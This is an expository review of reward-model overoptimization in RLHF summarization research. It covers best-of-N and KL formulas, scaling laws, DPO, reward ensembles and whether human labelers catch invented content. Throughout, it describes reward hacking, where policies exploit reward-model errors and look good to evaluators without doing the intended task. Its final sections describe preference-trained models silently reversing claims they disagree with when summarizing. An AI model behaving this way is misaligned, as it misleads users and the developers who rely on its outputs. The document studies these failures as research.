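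Stiennon and colleagues include eight summaries from an over-optimized policy, five of which end with "pls halp". In the reference summary of one post, a 28-year-old man would like to learn gymnastics. The policy's version begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". For a post about a broken fridge, the policy wrote "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???"

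The researchers call these summaries long, low quality and full of idiosyncrasies, but note that they still convey the rough gist of each post. The gymnast and the fridge are there, but the details are less reliable. One reference summary describes a girlfriend who hides what she does on social networks, and the policy's version has her "obsessively snooping through personal stuff". Six of the eight summaries also say that somebody had tried a compromise, and none of the references does. One or two of the posts may have included one, but a phrase that turns up in six unrelated stories is probably there because the reward model scored it highly.

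### Picking the best of many

A developer can also optimize a reward without training the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the supervised baseline writes N summaries of a post, and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest. A larger N means stronger optimization.

The KL divergence of this procedure has a simple formula. Rank all the summaries the baseline might write by their reward, and let $u$ be the probability that a random one scores lower than the summary in question. For a single random summary, every value of $u$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For the best of N, the probability density at $u$ is $N u^{N-1}$, because the other $N-1$ summaries must all score lower. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density over the summaries that win:

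$$\text{KL} = \log N + (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N},$$

since the average of $\log u$ for the winner is $-1/N$. For $N = 64$, this gives $4.16 - 0.98 = 3.17$, or about 3.2. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the formula is strictly an upper bound. The derivation assumes that no two summaries tie, whereas a real model can write the same summary twice.

Divergence grows slowly with N. It is 5.2 for 512 samples and 6.6 for 2,048, and reaching the 14 of OpenAI's larger policy would take about 3.3 million samples per post. Every summary also comes from the baseline, so selection is unlikely to return anything like "pls halp" at the end of every story.

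Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so it is a fair way to compare rewards measured on different scales. Stiennon and colleagues used it to optimize ROUGE and three of their reward models, with up to 2,048 samples from the 1.3B baseline. Labelers' preference for the summaries chosen using ROUGE peaked sooner, and at a substantially lower level, than their preference for those chosen using any of the reward models. ROUGE, the standard automatic score, was therefore even more prone to overoptimization than the learned rewards.

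When selection and reinforcement learning reached the same average reward, labelers judged their summaries to be of similar quality, but the trained policy had moved further from the baseline. A given KL divergence from the baseline therefore corresponds to different levels of reward for the two methods.

### A formula for the peak

Measuring such curves precisely takes far more human judgments than OpenAI could afford to collect. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores were treated as true quality. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimized against a small model and checked the results with the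 gold one.

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score, which starts at 0, closely followed one formula for best-of-N and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets the later loss, with separate values for each method. This $\beta$ is not the KL coefficient. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-N, the peak is at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, with a height of $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. For reinforcement learning, it is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, with a height of $\beta d$.

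The following example uses invented values, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for best-of-N and $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for reinforcement learning.

| KL divergence | Gold score, best-of-N | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 0.92 |
| 6.25 | 1.25 (peak) | 1.04 |
| 25 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 55 | – | 1.48 (peak) |
| 250 | – | 0.76 |

Best-of-N peaks here at about 1,400 samples. Losing the whole gain would take some 200 billion samples, so in practice a developer runs out of computing power first. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because a policy can drift to a divergence of 250 just by training for longer.

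Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it held when they tested it with 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right at very small divergences, because its slope becomes infinite there.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$ and a later, higher peak. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 learned almost nothing, and training on the same 2,000 four times brought no improvement. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A 6B policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2B one because it started better, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

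These results also help explain why quality falls instead of just leveling off. Suppose the learned reward equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and the noise has half the variance of quality. Choosing outputs with a higher reward then selects partly for noise, so a 3-point rise in reward brings only a 2-point rise in quality on average. Because quality still rises with reward, this noise can't explain a decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike any in the training data, in which features that used to accompany quality, such as length, no longer do.

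New labels on unfamiliar outputs should help if those outputs are the problem. Gao and colleagues calculated, but did not test, the effect of covering the same distance in $k$ rounds and training a new reward model for each. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the values of $d$ add up, the final score is $\beta d\log k$ higher than with one round. In the example above, two rounds would add about 1.0 to the old peak score of 1.48. OpenAI had done something similar in 2020, when it trained its final reward model partly on summaries from three policies optimized against an earlier reward model, with divergences of up to 19.

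### What the stand-in left out

The gold model made it possible to measure quality at every step, for reward models of many sizes, at almost no cost per judgment. But its scores were treated as the true quality, so its own mistakes could not appear in the results.

One of the printed examples shows such a mistake on the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small reward model picked the best of N answers, and the gold model scored its choice.

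| N | Chosen answer | Small model's score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole that lets water through and damages vehicles | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The tornado counts as overoptimization in this experiment because the small model scored the answer high and the gold model scored it low. The pothole is also a wrong answer, but it counts as a success because the gold model scored it above the sponge.

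The same thing can happen on a larger scale with human labels. If labelers favor long summaries too much, a gold model trained on their choices probably will too, and a policy that pads its summaries will seem to improve. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work, which measured the gap between a reward model and its labels but not the gap between the labels and what people want.

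The gold model was also perfectly consistent, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, however small the difference. OpenAI's labelers, by contrast, often disagreed about which summary was better. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) made a similar setup more realistic by flipping 25% of the labels at random. This imitates careless labelers, but not people who consistently make the same mistake.

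### How far the policy should move

In OpenAI's sweep, the KL penalty controlled how far each policy moved. Gao and colleagues found that a stronger penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence but didn't change the gold score at any given divergence. The penalty worked like early stopping, in that it could keep a policy from going past the peak gold score but didn't raise the peak. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

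Later work suggests that the KL penalty can still be hard to do without. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) tested an objective that encourages varied output but does not tie the policy to a reference model. At 2.8B parameters, learning rates above $10^{-7}$ consistently led to rapid overoptimization, while training with a KL penalty remained stable at a rate ten times as high. Limiting the size of each update, PPO's usual safeguard, only delayed the problem. The paper also found that the 2.8B model severely overoptimized at KL divergences where the 1B and 6.9B models had not collapsed, so a KL value that is safe for one model may not be safe for another.

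Aouad and colleagues connect the right distance to the amount of data. Their limit on the gain in true quality stops rising once the KL divergence exceeds $\ln(1+2pM)$, where $M$ is again the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of outputs relevant to a given prompt. Moving further only gives the policy more room to exploit errors. For OpenAI's 64,832 comparisons, that point is a divergence of about 11.8 if $p$ is 1 and 4.9 if $p$ is 0.001.

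OpenAI's final policies, at divergences of 14 and 18, were beyond both values, but that doesn't prove they had gone too far. Part of the divergence in reinforcement learning comes from changes that don't affect the reward, and labelers clearly preferred the results to the baseline's summaries. Aouad and colleagues tested their theory with best-of-N and with reweighted samples, but left human preferences and trained policies to future work. Their most useful result for a developer is probably that the justified divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units.

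### Overoptimization without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) and related methods have no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, and the policy generates no new text during training for one to misjudge, so one might expect overoptimization to disappear.

Overoptimization also occurs in direct alignment algorithms, which train a model on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained models of 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters on the TL;DR comparisons. They used three of these algorithms (DPO, IPO and SLiC), each at seven strengths of the KL constraint, and GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with the references. As the constraint loosened, win rates rose and then fell. With loose constraints, the 6.9B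 models were often at their best after a quarter of the training data, and their summaries got worse over the rest.

The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest, trained with IPO, showed little or no decline. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But Gao's best-of-N formula, a quadratic in the square root of the divergence, fitted about as well, so we can't tell from these data which formula is right.

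With the length correction described in the previous section, the 2.8B model's win rate still rose and then fell, and the decline may even have been steeper than without it.

This happens because the comparisons don't fully determine the policy. In DPO, the policy has an implicit reward, $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, which measures how much more likely a summary is under the policy than under the starting model. The loss depends only on the difference between the implicit rewards of the two summaries in each pair. Suppose a post has only three possible summaries. One labeler preferred the first to the second, another preferred the second, and nobody saw the third. The table shows two policies that fit these labels equally well.

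| | First summary | Second summary | Third summary (never compared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Policy A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Policy B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

Both policies treat the first two summaries alike, so their losses are identical. But Policy B almost always writes a summary that no labeler has ever judged. Real training doesn't have to produce a policy like B, but nothing in the loss prevents it. Rafailov and colleagues saw this tendency in a toy problem with a single comparison between two short sequences. During training, both sequences became less likely, and some sequences that were not in the data gained substantial probability.

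DPO is a more direct route to the same failure. With a separate reward model, the policy must first produce an output that the reward model scores too highly. In DPO, the implicit reward and the policy are the same network, so an error in the reward for unseen summaries immediately changes what the policy writes.

The one weakness in this evidence is that GPT-4, not people, judged the summaries. But a model judge is more likely to miss a real decline than to produce a false one of this shape across three methods. Neither the loss nor the policy's accuracy in ranking the comparisons had much to do with the quality of its summaries, so the decline could not be predicted from the fit to the training data.

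### Ensembles

Different reward models trained on the same comparisons tend to make different mistakes, so a natural defense is to train several and distrust the scores where they differ. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds and tried three ways of combining their scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance.

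Suppose four of the five models score a bad output 2 and the fifth mistakenly scores it 6, while all five score a better output 2.5. The last row shows a mistake that all five share.

| Output | Scores | Average | Lowest | Average − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better output | 2.5 from all five | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Bad output, one model fooled | 2, 2, 2, 2, 6 | 2.8 | 2 | 1.52 |
| Bad output, all models fooled | 6 from all five | 6 | 6 | 6 |

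A single faulty reward model can inflate the average score of a bad summary. The two cautious rules avoid this problem, but no rule helps when every model makes the same error.

In Coste and colleagues' experiments with a gold model, best-of-N with the cautious rules showed no overoptimization with up to 12,500 samples, even when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Using the simple average led to overoptimization on those noisy labels. With reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, prevented it. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the quality the policy reached.

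Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic after testing ensembles on human comparisons, including OpenAI's. Some of their ensembles combined reward models that shared a pretrained network, while others combined models that had been pretrained separately. On TL;DR, with best-of-N, the summaries chosen by the separately pretrained ensemble beat the baseline's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for single reward models. Under reinforcement learning, separate pretraining also made overoptimization rarer but didn't eliminate it.

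The ensemble did not correct mistakes that all its reward models shared. When the policy was trained against separately pretrained reward models, its TL;DR summaries doubled in length, as did the longest stretch of text they shared with the post, allowing for gaps. The summaries that labelers preferred had been only slightly longer than the ones they rejected, and had copied only slightly more. In a dialogue task, about half of the ensemble-trained policy's answers became lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the training data. Reward models in an ensemble are most likely to disagree about close calls of the kind they trained on. Far from that data, they can all extend the same trend and agree on a wrong score.

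The two papers' conclusions differ partly because they used different evaluators. A gold model can't reveal a mistake that the reward models learned from its labels. Eisenstein and colleagues encountered a milder version of this problem. They scored policies with both a larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons and a general language model that had not seen them. The language model's scores showed more overoptimization.

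Pretraining each ensemble member separately takes a lot of compute, and later research has mostly looked for ensembles that need less. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews several, including reward models that share one network but have separate output layers, ensembles of small add-on modules, and averages of several models' parameters. The add-on and parameter-averaging methods known to Eisenstein and colleagues all started from a single pretrained model, so they lacked the separate pretraining that made the members' mistakes differ.

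### A failure that was easy to see

There is strong evidence that overoptimization is real and general. In the 2020 experiments, people judged the summaries, so the decline can't be an artifact of using a model as judge. The same rise and fall appeared in later experiments with other algorithms, tasks and model families, and with both simulated and human labels.

The samples from the sweep are a poorer guide to what overoptimization looks like. They come from a policy with a KL divergence of 250, many times that of any policy OpenAI used. Just past the peak, where a developer is more likely to end up by accident, the summaries were presumably less strange, and their faults may have been harder to name. At 250, a developer could have noticed the problem without labelers, by reading a few outputs or checking the divergence.

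Many of the failed summaries in later experiments were still written in good English, including some that were twice as long as they should have been or largely copied from the post. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the failure in today's large models rarely looks like a collapse. More often, the model learns to look good to its evaluator without doing what its developers wanted.

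For such failures, even the rise and fall in labelers' preference might not appear. Their preference fell in 2020 because they could see that the summaries had become worse. If they had shared the reward model's mistake, or had been unable to notice it, their preference would have kept rising with the reward, and the experiment would have shown steady progress. The sweep therefore supports stopping before measured quality falls, but it does not show that measured quality will fall when something has gone wrong.

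The compromise that appeared in six of the eight printed summaries is a small example. The text around it was so garbled that a labeler could reject the summary without checking it against the post. In a fluent summary, a labeler would have caught the compromise only by rereading the post.

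## Whether human preference notices invented content

A made-up detail looks like extra information until somebody checks it against the source. Training on human comparisons can discourage such details only if labelers check often enough and give the errors they find more weight than whatever else they like about the summary.

### Accuracy as one score among four

Accuracy was one of the four ratings that OpenAI's labelers gave TL;DR summaries, along with coverage, coherence and overall quality. Feedback training raised it, though less than it raised coverage. Every model did well on coherence, so that rating did little to separate them. Stiennon and colleagues defined the accuracy and coverage scales as follows:

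| Score | Accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completely wrong or made up | Nothing relevant to the post |
| 4 | At least one substantial statement that the post doesn't contain or that contradicts it | At least one important piece of information missing |
| 5 | The highest possible score with any unsupported statement, however small | – |
| 7 | No incorrect statements or misleading implications | All the important information |

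On this scale, even a trivial invention lowers the highest possible accuracy score by two points. But labelers could still give a summary with an invented detail a 7 for overall quality, which they judged by how well the summary represented the post. The comparisons that trained the reward model recorded even less, because a labeler had to weigh every strength and weakness in a single choice. In the dispute over the wedding-dress summaries, four of seven labelers chose the inaccurate one, which covered more of the story.

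The rise in average accuracy means that labelers' choices carried some information about errors, but it doesn't show how often the trained policy still made things up. A model could average 6.4, for example, by making substantial inventions (a score of 4) in 20% of its summaries and no errors in the rest, or by making a small slip (a score of 5) in 30% and no errors in the rest.

One comparison the researchers drew at random shows the kind of error that remained. The post is by a vet's assistant whose family has tried almost everything against fleas, and only a drug called Comfortis has worked. The dogs have taken it for a year without trouble, but the writer has read about severe reactions in other dogs. The final 6.7B policy wrote both summaries. According to the first, fleas are becoming resistant to most products, "including Comfortis". According to the second, nothing has worked and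 Comfortis is "not a long term solution". Both are fluent and on topic, but neither mentions that the drug works.

Some made-up numbers show how such errors can survive training. Take a summary and a second version of it with one invented detail. Suppose that 57% of the labelers who miss the error choose the version with the detail, because it seems fuller, while only 27% of those who notice it do. If a share $d$ of labelers notice, the share choosing the invented version is

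$$0.57(1-d) + 0.27d,$$

which drops below one half only when $d$ is above 0.23. If just one labeler in five notices, 51% choose the invention and its reward is slightly higher. With the KL coefficient at 0.05, the ideal policy would then favor it by about 2.2 to 1, if the baseline was equally likely to write either version.

### What imitation learns from bad references

Imitation has no such check, since it treats every word of the reference summary as correct. Stiennon and colleagues examined the 20 CNN/DM highlights, out of 143, that labelers had rated furthest below lead-3, and found that ten contained information absent from the article. Those ten are 7% of the 143, but the true rate is probably higher, because some of the other 123 may also have contained inventions.

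The human judges did mark these highlights down. Leaving out the 20 judgments would have raised the highlights' relative score by about half a point. But 13 of the 20 highlights lacked a key point, and at least three of those also contained invented content, so it is impossible to tell how much of the penalty was for invention.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of this fault passes to models that learn from the references. Three crowdworkers marked each summary as faithful to the article or not. The comparison covered CNN/DM and XSUM. XSUM is a set of BBC articles that uses each article's bold opening sentence as the reference. The standard version removes that sentence from the article, so any fact that appeared only there looks invented. Instruct Davinci was a 175-billion-parameter OpenAI model tuned to follow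 instructions.

| Share of summaries judged faithful | CNN/DM | XSUM |
|---|---|---|
| Reference summaries | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| Pegasus, fine-tuned on the references | 0.97 | 0.57 |
| Instruct Davinci, no examples | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Instruct Davinci, shown five references | 0.98 | 0.77 |

On XSUM, five examples in the prompt lowered the same model's faithfulness by 20 points. On CNN/DM they made almost no difference, and Pegasus was more faithful than the references it had learned from. Copying probably explains this, because a model that learns to copy from the article has fewer chances to invent content, however bad its references are. By the measure in OpenAI's paper, 37% of the word pairs in the CNN/DM highlights come from the article in order, compared with 69% in summaries by T5, another model fine-tuned on those highlights.

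TL;DR references have their own fault, because the person who wrote the post knows more than it contains. In the beach-date example, the writer describes being "really nervous and excited" and "a bit scared" in the post, but uses "terrified" in the TL;DR. The writer may well have been terrified, but a model that imitates this learns to intensify feelings it has no way of knowing.

### Confident wording and overall scores

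Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested directly how much an overall score reflects factual errors. One group of crowdworkers checked 900 texts for ten kinds of error, answering yes or no for each. A separate group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Only some of the texts were news summaries; the others were product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models of the time wrote most of the 900 texts, and the rest were the datasets' own reference texts.

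The researchers then used Lasso regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. In its usual form, this method chooses the weights $w_k$ and the constant $b$ that minimize

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(s_i - b - \sum_k w_k e_{ik}\Big)^2 + \alpha\sum_k |w_k|.$$

Here $s_i$ is the average overall score of text $i$, $e_{ik}$ records whether annotators found error $k$ in it, and $n$ is the number of texts. The last term pushes small weights to zero. Refusing a reasonable request had the largest weight. Factual mistakes and inconsistency had far smaller weights. Inconsistency means misrepresenting the material in the request, and corresponds to unfaithfulness in a summary. Four kinds of error, including harmful content and bad grammar, had zero weight.

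Those four zeros are not evidence that people ignore harm or grammar, because each of these errors appeared in fewer than 1% of the texts. If errors occur independently, the last term shrinks the weight of an error with frequency $p$ by $\alpha/(p(1-p))$. This experiment set $\alpha$ to 0.01, so an error in 1% of texts would have to lower the score by more than a full point to get a nonzero weight.

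Factual mistakes and inconsistency may have low weights because raters noticed these errors but cared little about them, or because people failed to find them. Annotators agreed less about factual errors than about any other kind, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.64 compared with 0.94 for refusals, which suggests that difficulty finding them was part of the reason. Either way, the scores provide little information for reward learning about whether a text is true.

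Asking about errors separately didn't fully solve this. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed a response that the same model had written for a different request. The mismatch should lower the response's relevance score without affecting its factual accuracy, but annotators marked these responses as containing more factual errors. They seem to have formed a general impression first and let it influence their answers to the specific questions.

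A second experiment tested whether a confident tone hides errors. The researchers had models write some texts "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" and others cautiously and uncertainly. They checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves and compared their results with the crowdworkers'. Crowdworkers missed factual errors and inconsistencies in general, with more missed in assertive texts and fewer in cautious ones. The crowdworkers estimated more factual errors in cautious texts than in texts with no instruction about tone, while the researchers estimated fewer. The researchers thought the cautious texts contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

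Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality, at 0.68. This alone doesn't prove bias, since better answers may deserve more confidence. But if people reward assertiveness directly, training on their preferences will increase it, making errors in the text harder to notice. Llama 2 13B, which was trained extensively on human preferences, was more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. Hosking and colleagues call this finding preliminary. It concerns only one model, which also differed from the others in ways besides its preference training.

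OpenAI's labelers were probably better at catching errors than these crowdworkers. Their training, and their habit of interpreting each summary before reading the post, should have made contradictions easier to spot. The models in Hosking's experiment are also several generations old. But the preference for confident wording has persisted, and in 2026 all five reward models that Fein and colleagues probed penalized expressions of doubt.

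### Human and AI labels on the same posts

If invented content survives because labelers overlook it, a more careful labeler should produce a more faithful policy. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared human and AI labels on summary pairs from OpenAI's TL;DR dataset. They trained one reward model on the original human choices and another on the choices of Google's large PaLM 2 model, which judged the same pairs after writing out its thoughts on their coherence, accuracy and coverage. They then used each reward model to train a policy from the same small supervised baseline.

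People preferred summaries from the policy trained on human labels to the baseline's 73% of the time, and summaries from the policy trained on AI labels 71% of the time. The two policies tied when compared directly. But when Lee and colleagues read the summaries, they saw cases where only the policy trained on human labels had hallucinated. One of its summaries gave the writer's age as 20, which the post neither stated nor implied.

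To test this impression, they had people rank 70 pairs of summaries for accuracy, coverage and coherence without knowing which policy wrote each one. The differences were not statistically significant, but a moderate advantage for either policy could easily have gone undetected. If each pair counted as one vote, significance would require a split of about 62% to 38%.

Several summaries from the policy trained on AI labels ended with "How do I get over this?" when the writer had asked no such question. OpenAI's 1.3B reward model, which was trained on human labels, also favored an added closing question, so the tendency probably comes from the TL;DR data, which contains many requests for advice.

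Lee and colleagues left a larger comparison to future work. PaLM 2 is now as dated as the models in Hosking's experiment. Later researchers have mostly studied the broader question of whether finished models write more or less faithful summaries than people do, and their findings conflict.

### Model summaries and human ones

Pu, Gao and Wan (2023) began the case for the models in *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*. They collected 50 new source texts for each of five tasks: summarizing single news articles, groups of articles, dialogues and computer code, and summarizing English articles in Chinese. Two annotators per task compared the summaries in pairs, and in all five tasks the annotators preferred those by GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to the human references. Pu, Gao and Wan conclude that most conventional summarization research is no longer necessary.

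The result of that comparison depended on the quality of the reference summaries. Zhang and colleagues paid freelance writers to summarize 100 news articles in about 50 words each and kept the model's summaries to the same length. Crowdworkers judged 98% of Instruct Davinci's summaries faithful, compared with 93% of the freelancers' and an average of 64% of the original references. In direct comparisons between the model's and the freelancers' summaries, people had no overall preference. Individuals agreed little (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07), with some consistently favoring the model and others the writers.

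The model was highly faithful because it copied long stretches of the article. These averaged 12.1 words, compared with 2.1 for the freelancers, who never copied a whole sentence. The "smart copier" of 2019 behaved similarly and was also more accurate than the policy that paraphrased. Staying close to the article is a safe way to be faithful, but it is little evidence that a model can restate a point correctly in its own words.

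The share of votes that models win can also exaggerate their lead over human writers. In *Can Large Language Model Summarizers Adapt to Diverse Scientific Communication Goals?* (2024), model summaries of scientific papers won 83% of the votes for best summary. But each vote was a choice among two model summaries and one human summary, so random voting would have given the models 67%. The evaluators also judged from the paper's abstract, which would not show them whether a detail missing from it was real or invented. The researchers declined to claim that the models' summaries were superior.

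Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest recent evidence on the other side in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5 on much harder material: long Chinese fiction, popular science, groups of news articles, videos of academic talks, and EU legal texts in 24 languages. Three annotators rated each summary for informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, and ranked the human reference and the five model summaries without knowing who wrote which.

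The human summary ranked higher than the model's 66% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. On a five-point scale, human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, but GPT's and Claude's scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the human ones on coherence. When the five models judged summaries other than their own, they favored the human ones even more often, 70% to 95% of the time. Replacing the references with newly written summaries, which no model could have seen in training, widened the human lead on informativeness and faithfulness.

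Liu and colleagues suggest that earlier studies favored models because a single overall judgment mixes fluency with content. This can't be the whole explanation, since their own annotators also ranked the summaries overall and put the human ones first. Rating faithfulness and informativeness separately may have made those annotators think about content before they ranked. The material also differed, since selecting and combining points from a long legal text or a lecture is harder than shortening a news story, and most of the reference summaries in this study were far better than website highlights. Length bias is an unlikely cause, because the human summaries were shorter.

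The two sets of results therefore conflict less than the papers' titles do. By 2023, models had matched competent writers on short news articles, but models from early 2026 were still behind on long or specialized sources, at least when given a plain prompt. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models, which may have narrowed the gap.

### Checking against the source or against the world

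The studies also disagree about what counts as a hallucination. Pu and colleagues checked GPT-4's summaries and the human ones against the source alone, and classified each error as intrinsic (it conflicts with the source) or extrinsic (it adds something the source doesn't contain). Their counts and percentages imply roughly these numbers:

| Task | Human: conflicts | Human: additions | GPT-4: conflicts | GPT-4: additions |
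|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single news articles | 5 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Groups of articles | 17 | 45 | 3 | 2 |
| English to Chinese | 10 | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| Dialogue | 7 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Code | 5 | 41 | 6 | 3 |
| **Total** | **44** | **107** | **26** | **17** |

Altogether, the human summaries contained 151 hallucinated sentences and GPT-4's contained 43. If additions are excluded, the totals fall to 44 and 26, and GPT-4 has one more error than the human writers in the code task. So most of the models' advantage in factual consistency depends on counting additions as errors.

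Liu and colleagues object to that rule. A science journalist may explain a technical term that the original paper didn't, and the explanation can be true and useful. They argue that people more often add this kind of background, while models more often add fabrications, so checking against the source alone penalizes people more. They used four automatic methods that split a summary into single claims and look each one up in outside sources. Human summaries scored higher under all four, by 0.04 to 0.13 on average.

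The choice between the two checks mattered less in their data than this argument suggests. When the source was the only standard, the human references scored below the models' average on just one of the five datasets, the popular-science articles, where the prompt had invited explanations. The outside check also has weaknesses, since web searches may find little about Chinese novels or obscure EU legislation.

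The two checks measure different things, and each accepts something the other rejects:

| Statement in the summary | Check against the source | Check against outside knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| In the source and true | Pass | Pass |
| True but not in the source | Fail | Pass |
| False and not in the source | Fail | Fail |
| In the source but false | Pass | Fail |

A TL;DR summary can realistically be checked only against the post, because nobody can look up whether a stranger's boyfriend plays too many video games. A summary of a public document can also be checked against outside facts, but that check is misleading when the document contains a false claim. A summary that reports the claim accurately fails the outside check, while one that silently corrects it passes.

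### When a model changes the source's claim

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, tested whether models make that replacement. They wrote 940 pairs of documents, averaging 264 words, in the style of a report on a large scientific study. The documents in each pair differ only in their central claim, which agrees with what models believe in the confirming version and conflicts with it in the opposing version. Each model had to summarize the document in one sentence, and another language model classified the result. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a separate note that the claim might be wrong.

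The main measure is the FaithGap, the difference between the two rates of faithful summaries:

$$\text{FaithGap} = \text{FaithRate(confirming)} - \text{FaithRate(opposing)}.$$

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was faithful to 99.0% of confirming documents and 66.7% of opposing ones, a gap of 32.3 percentage points. A model that was simply bad at summarizing would do badly on both versions, so its gap would be near zero. All the aligned models tested had a positive gap on this prompt. The smallest was 3.8 points, and Claude's was the largest.

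In this failure, the model removes, weakens or reverses something the source contains, whereas in ordinary hallucination it adds something the source lacks, such as the age of 20 in the TL;DR example. Suppose a document reports that a study confirmed a probability of 0.9, and the correct value is 0.14. A summary stating that the study confirmed 0.14 is also unsupported, and a careful comparison with the source would catch it. But most tests of summarizers use sources that contain nothing for a model to object to, so the error never appears. Human raters may not catch it either, because a rater who relies on general knowledge will find the altered summary more believable than the faithful one.

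The gap grew sharply during preference training in Tulu-3 70B, an open model whose developers published its intermediate versions. The developers trained it first on example responses and then on preference pairs with DPO.

| Tulu-3 70B | After imitation | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| FaithGap, all topics (points) | 4.2 | 31.2 |
| Faithful summaries, safety topics | 90.9% | 36.3% |
| Claim reversed without notice, safety topics | 6.2% | 46.9% |
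| Claim weakened by hedging, safety topics | 2.3% | 4.9% |

After DPO, the model reversed the claim in almost half of its summaries on safety topics, which include health misinformation and social bias. It rarely hedged, so someone reading only the summary would have no sign that the claim had been reversed.

The FaithGap doesn't separate these silent reversals from failures that a reader can see, such as refusals, which are unhelpful but don't mislead anyone about the source. Claude Sonnet had a slightly larger gap than Tulu, but on safety topics it refused 46.6% of the time and silently reversed the claim only 1.3% of the time.

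The official tone of the documents also mattered. On 328 real social-media posts containing health misinformation, seven models were unfaithful 37% to 46% of the time, but they nearly always weakened the claim rather than reversing it. Across two kinds of prompt, only two of 4,592 responses silently reversed the claim.

OpenAI's experiments could hardly have revealed this problem, because most TL;DR posts are stories about the writer's own relationships, and a model has no prior belief about who said what to whom. Zahraei and colleagues found a gap near zero on topics where models have no firm belief, such as disputed moral and political questions.

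### The preference pairs or the safety data

The reversals were concentrated in safety topics, so the most obvious possible cause is the safety examples in the training data, which teach models to refuse or correct harmful content. Zahraei and colleagues tested this by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Tulu 3's data, once with the safety examples and once without.

| FaithGap (points) | With safety data | Without safety data |
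|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 9.7 | 8.7 |
| After DPO | 21.8 | 20.2 |
| Added by DPO | 12.1 | 11.5 |

With the safety data removed, DPO still produced 95% of the original increase in the gap. On safety topics, the gap after DPO shrank by 7.5 points, but faithfulness to false facts and wrong mathematics became slightly worse. The safety data therefore causes unfaithfulness on safety topics but is only a minor cause of the overall gap.

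This result limits the paper's own explanation, that the preference pairs mark faithful summaries of objectionable claims as the rejected answer. Most such pairs would be in the safety data, which barely affected the gap. Scores from the Tulu 3 reward model also limit this explanation. The model scored the faithful summary higher in 97.4% of pairs on topics without firm beliefs and in 78.6% on safety topics, although a second way of constructing the pairs gave a different result. By the first measure, the training signal favored faithfulness on all topics, but least on those where models failed most.

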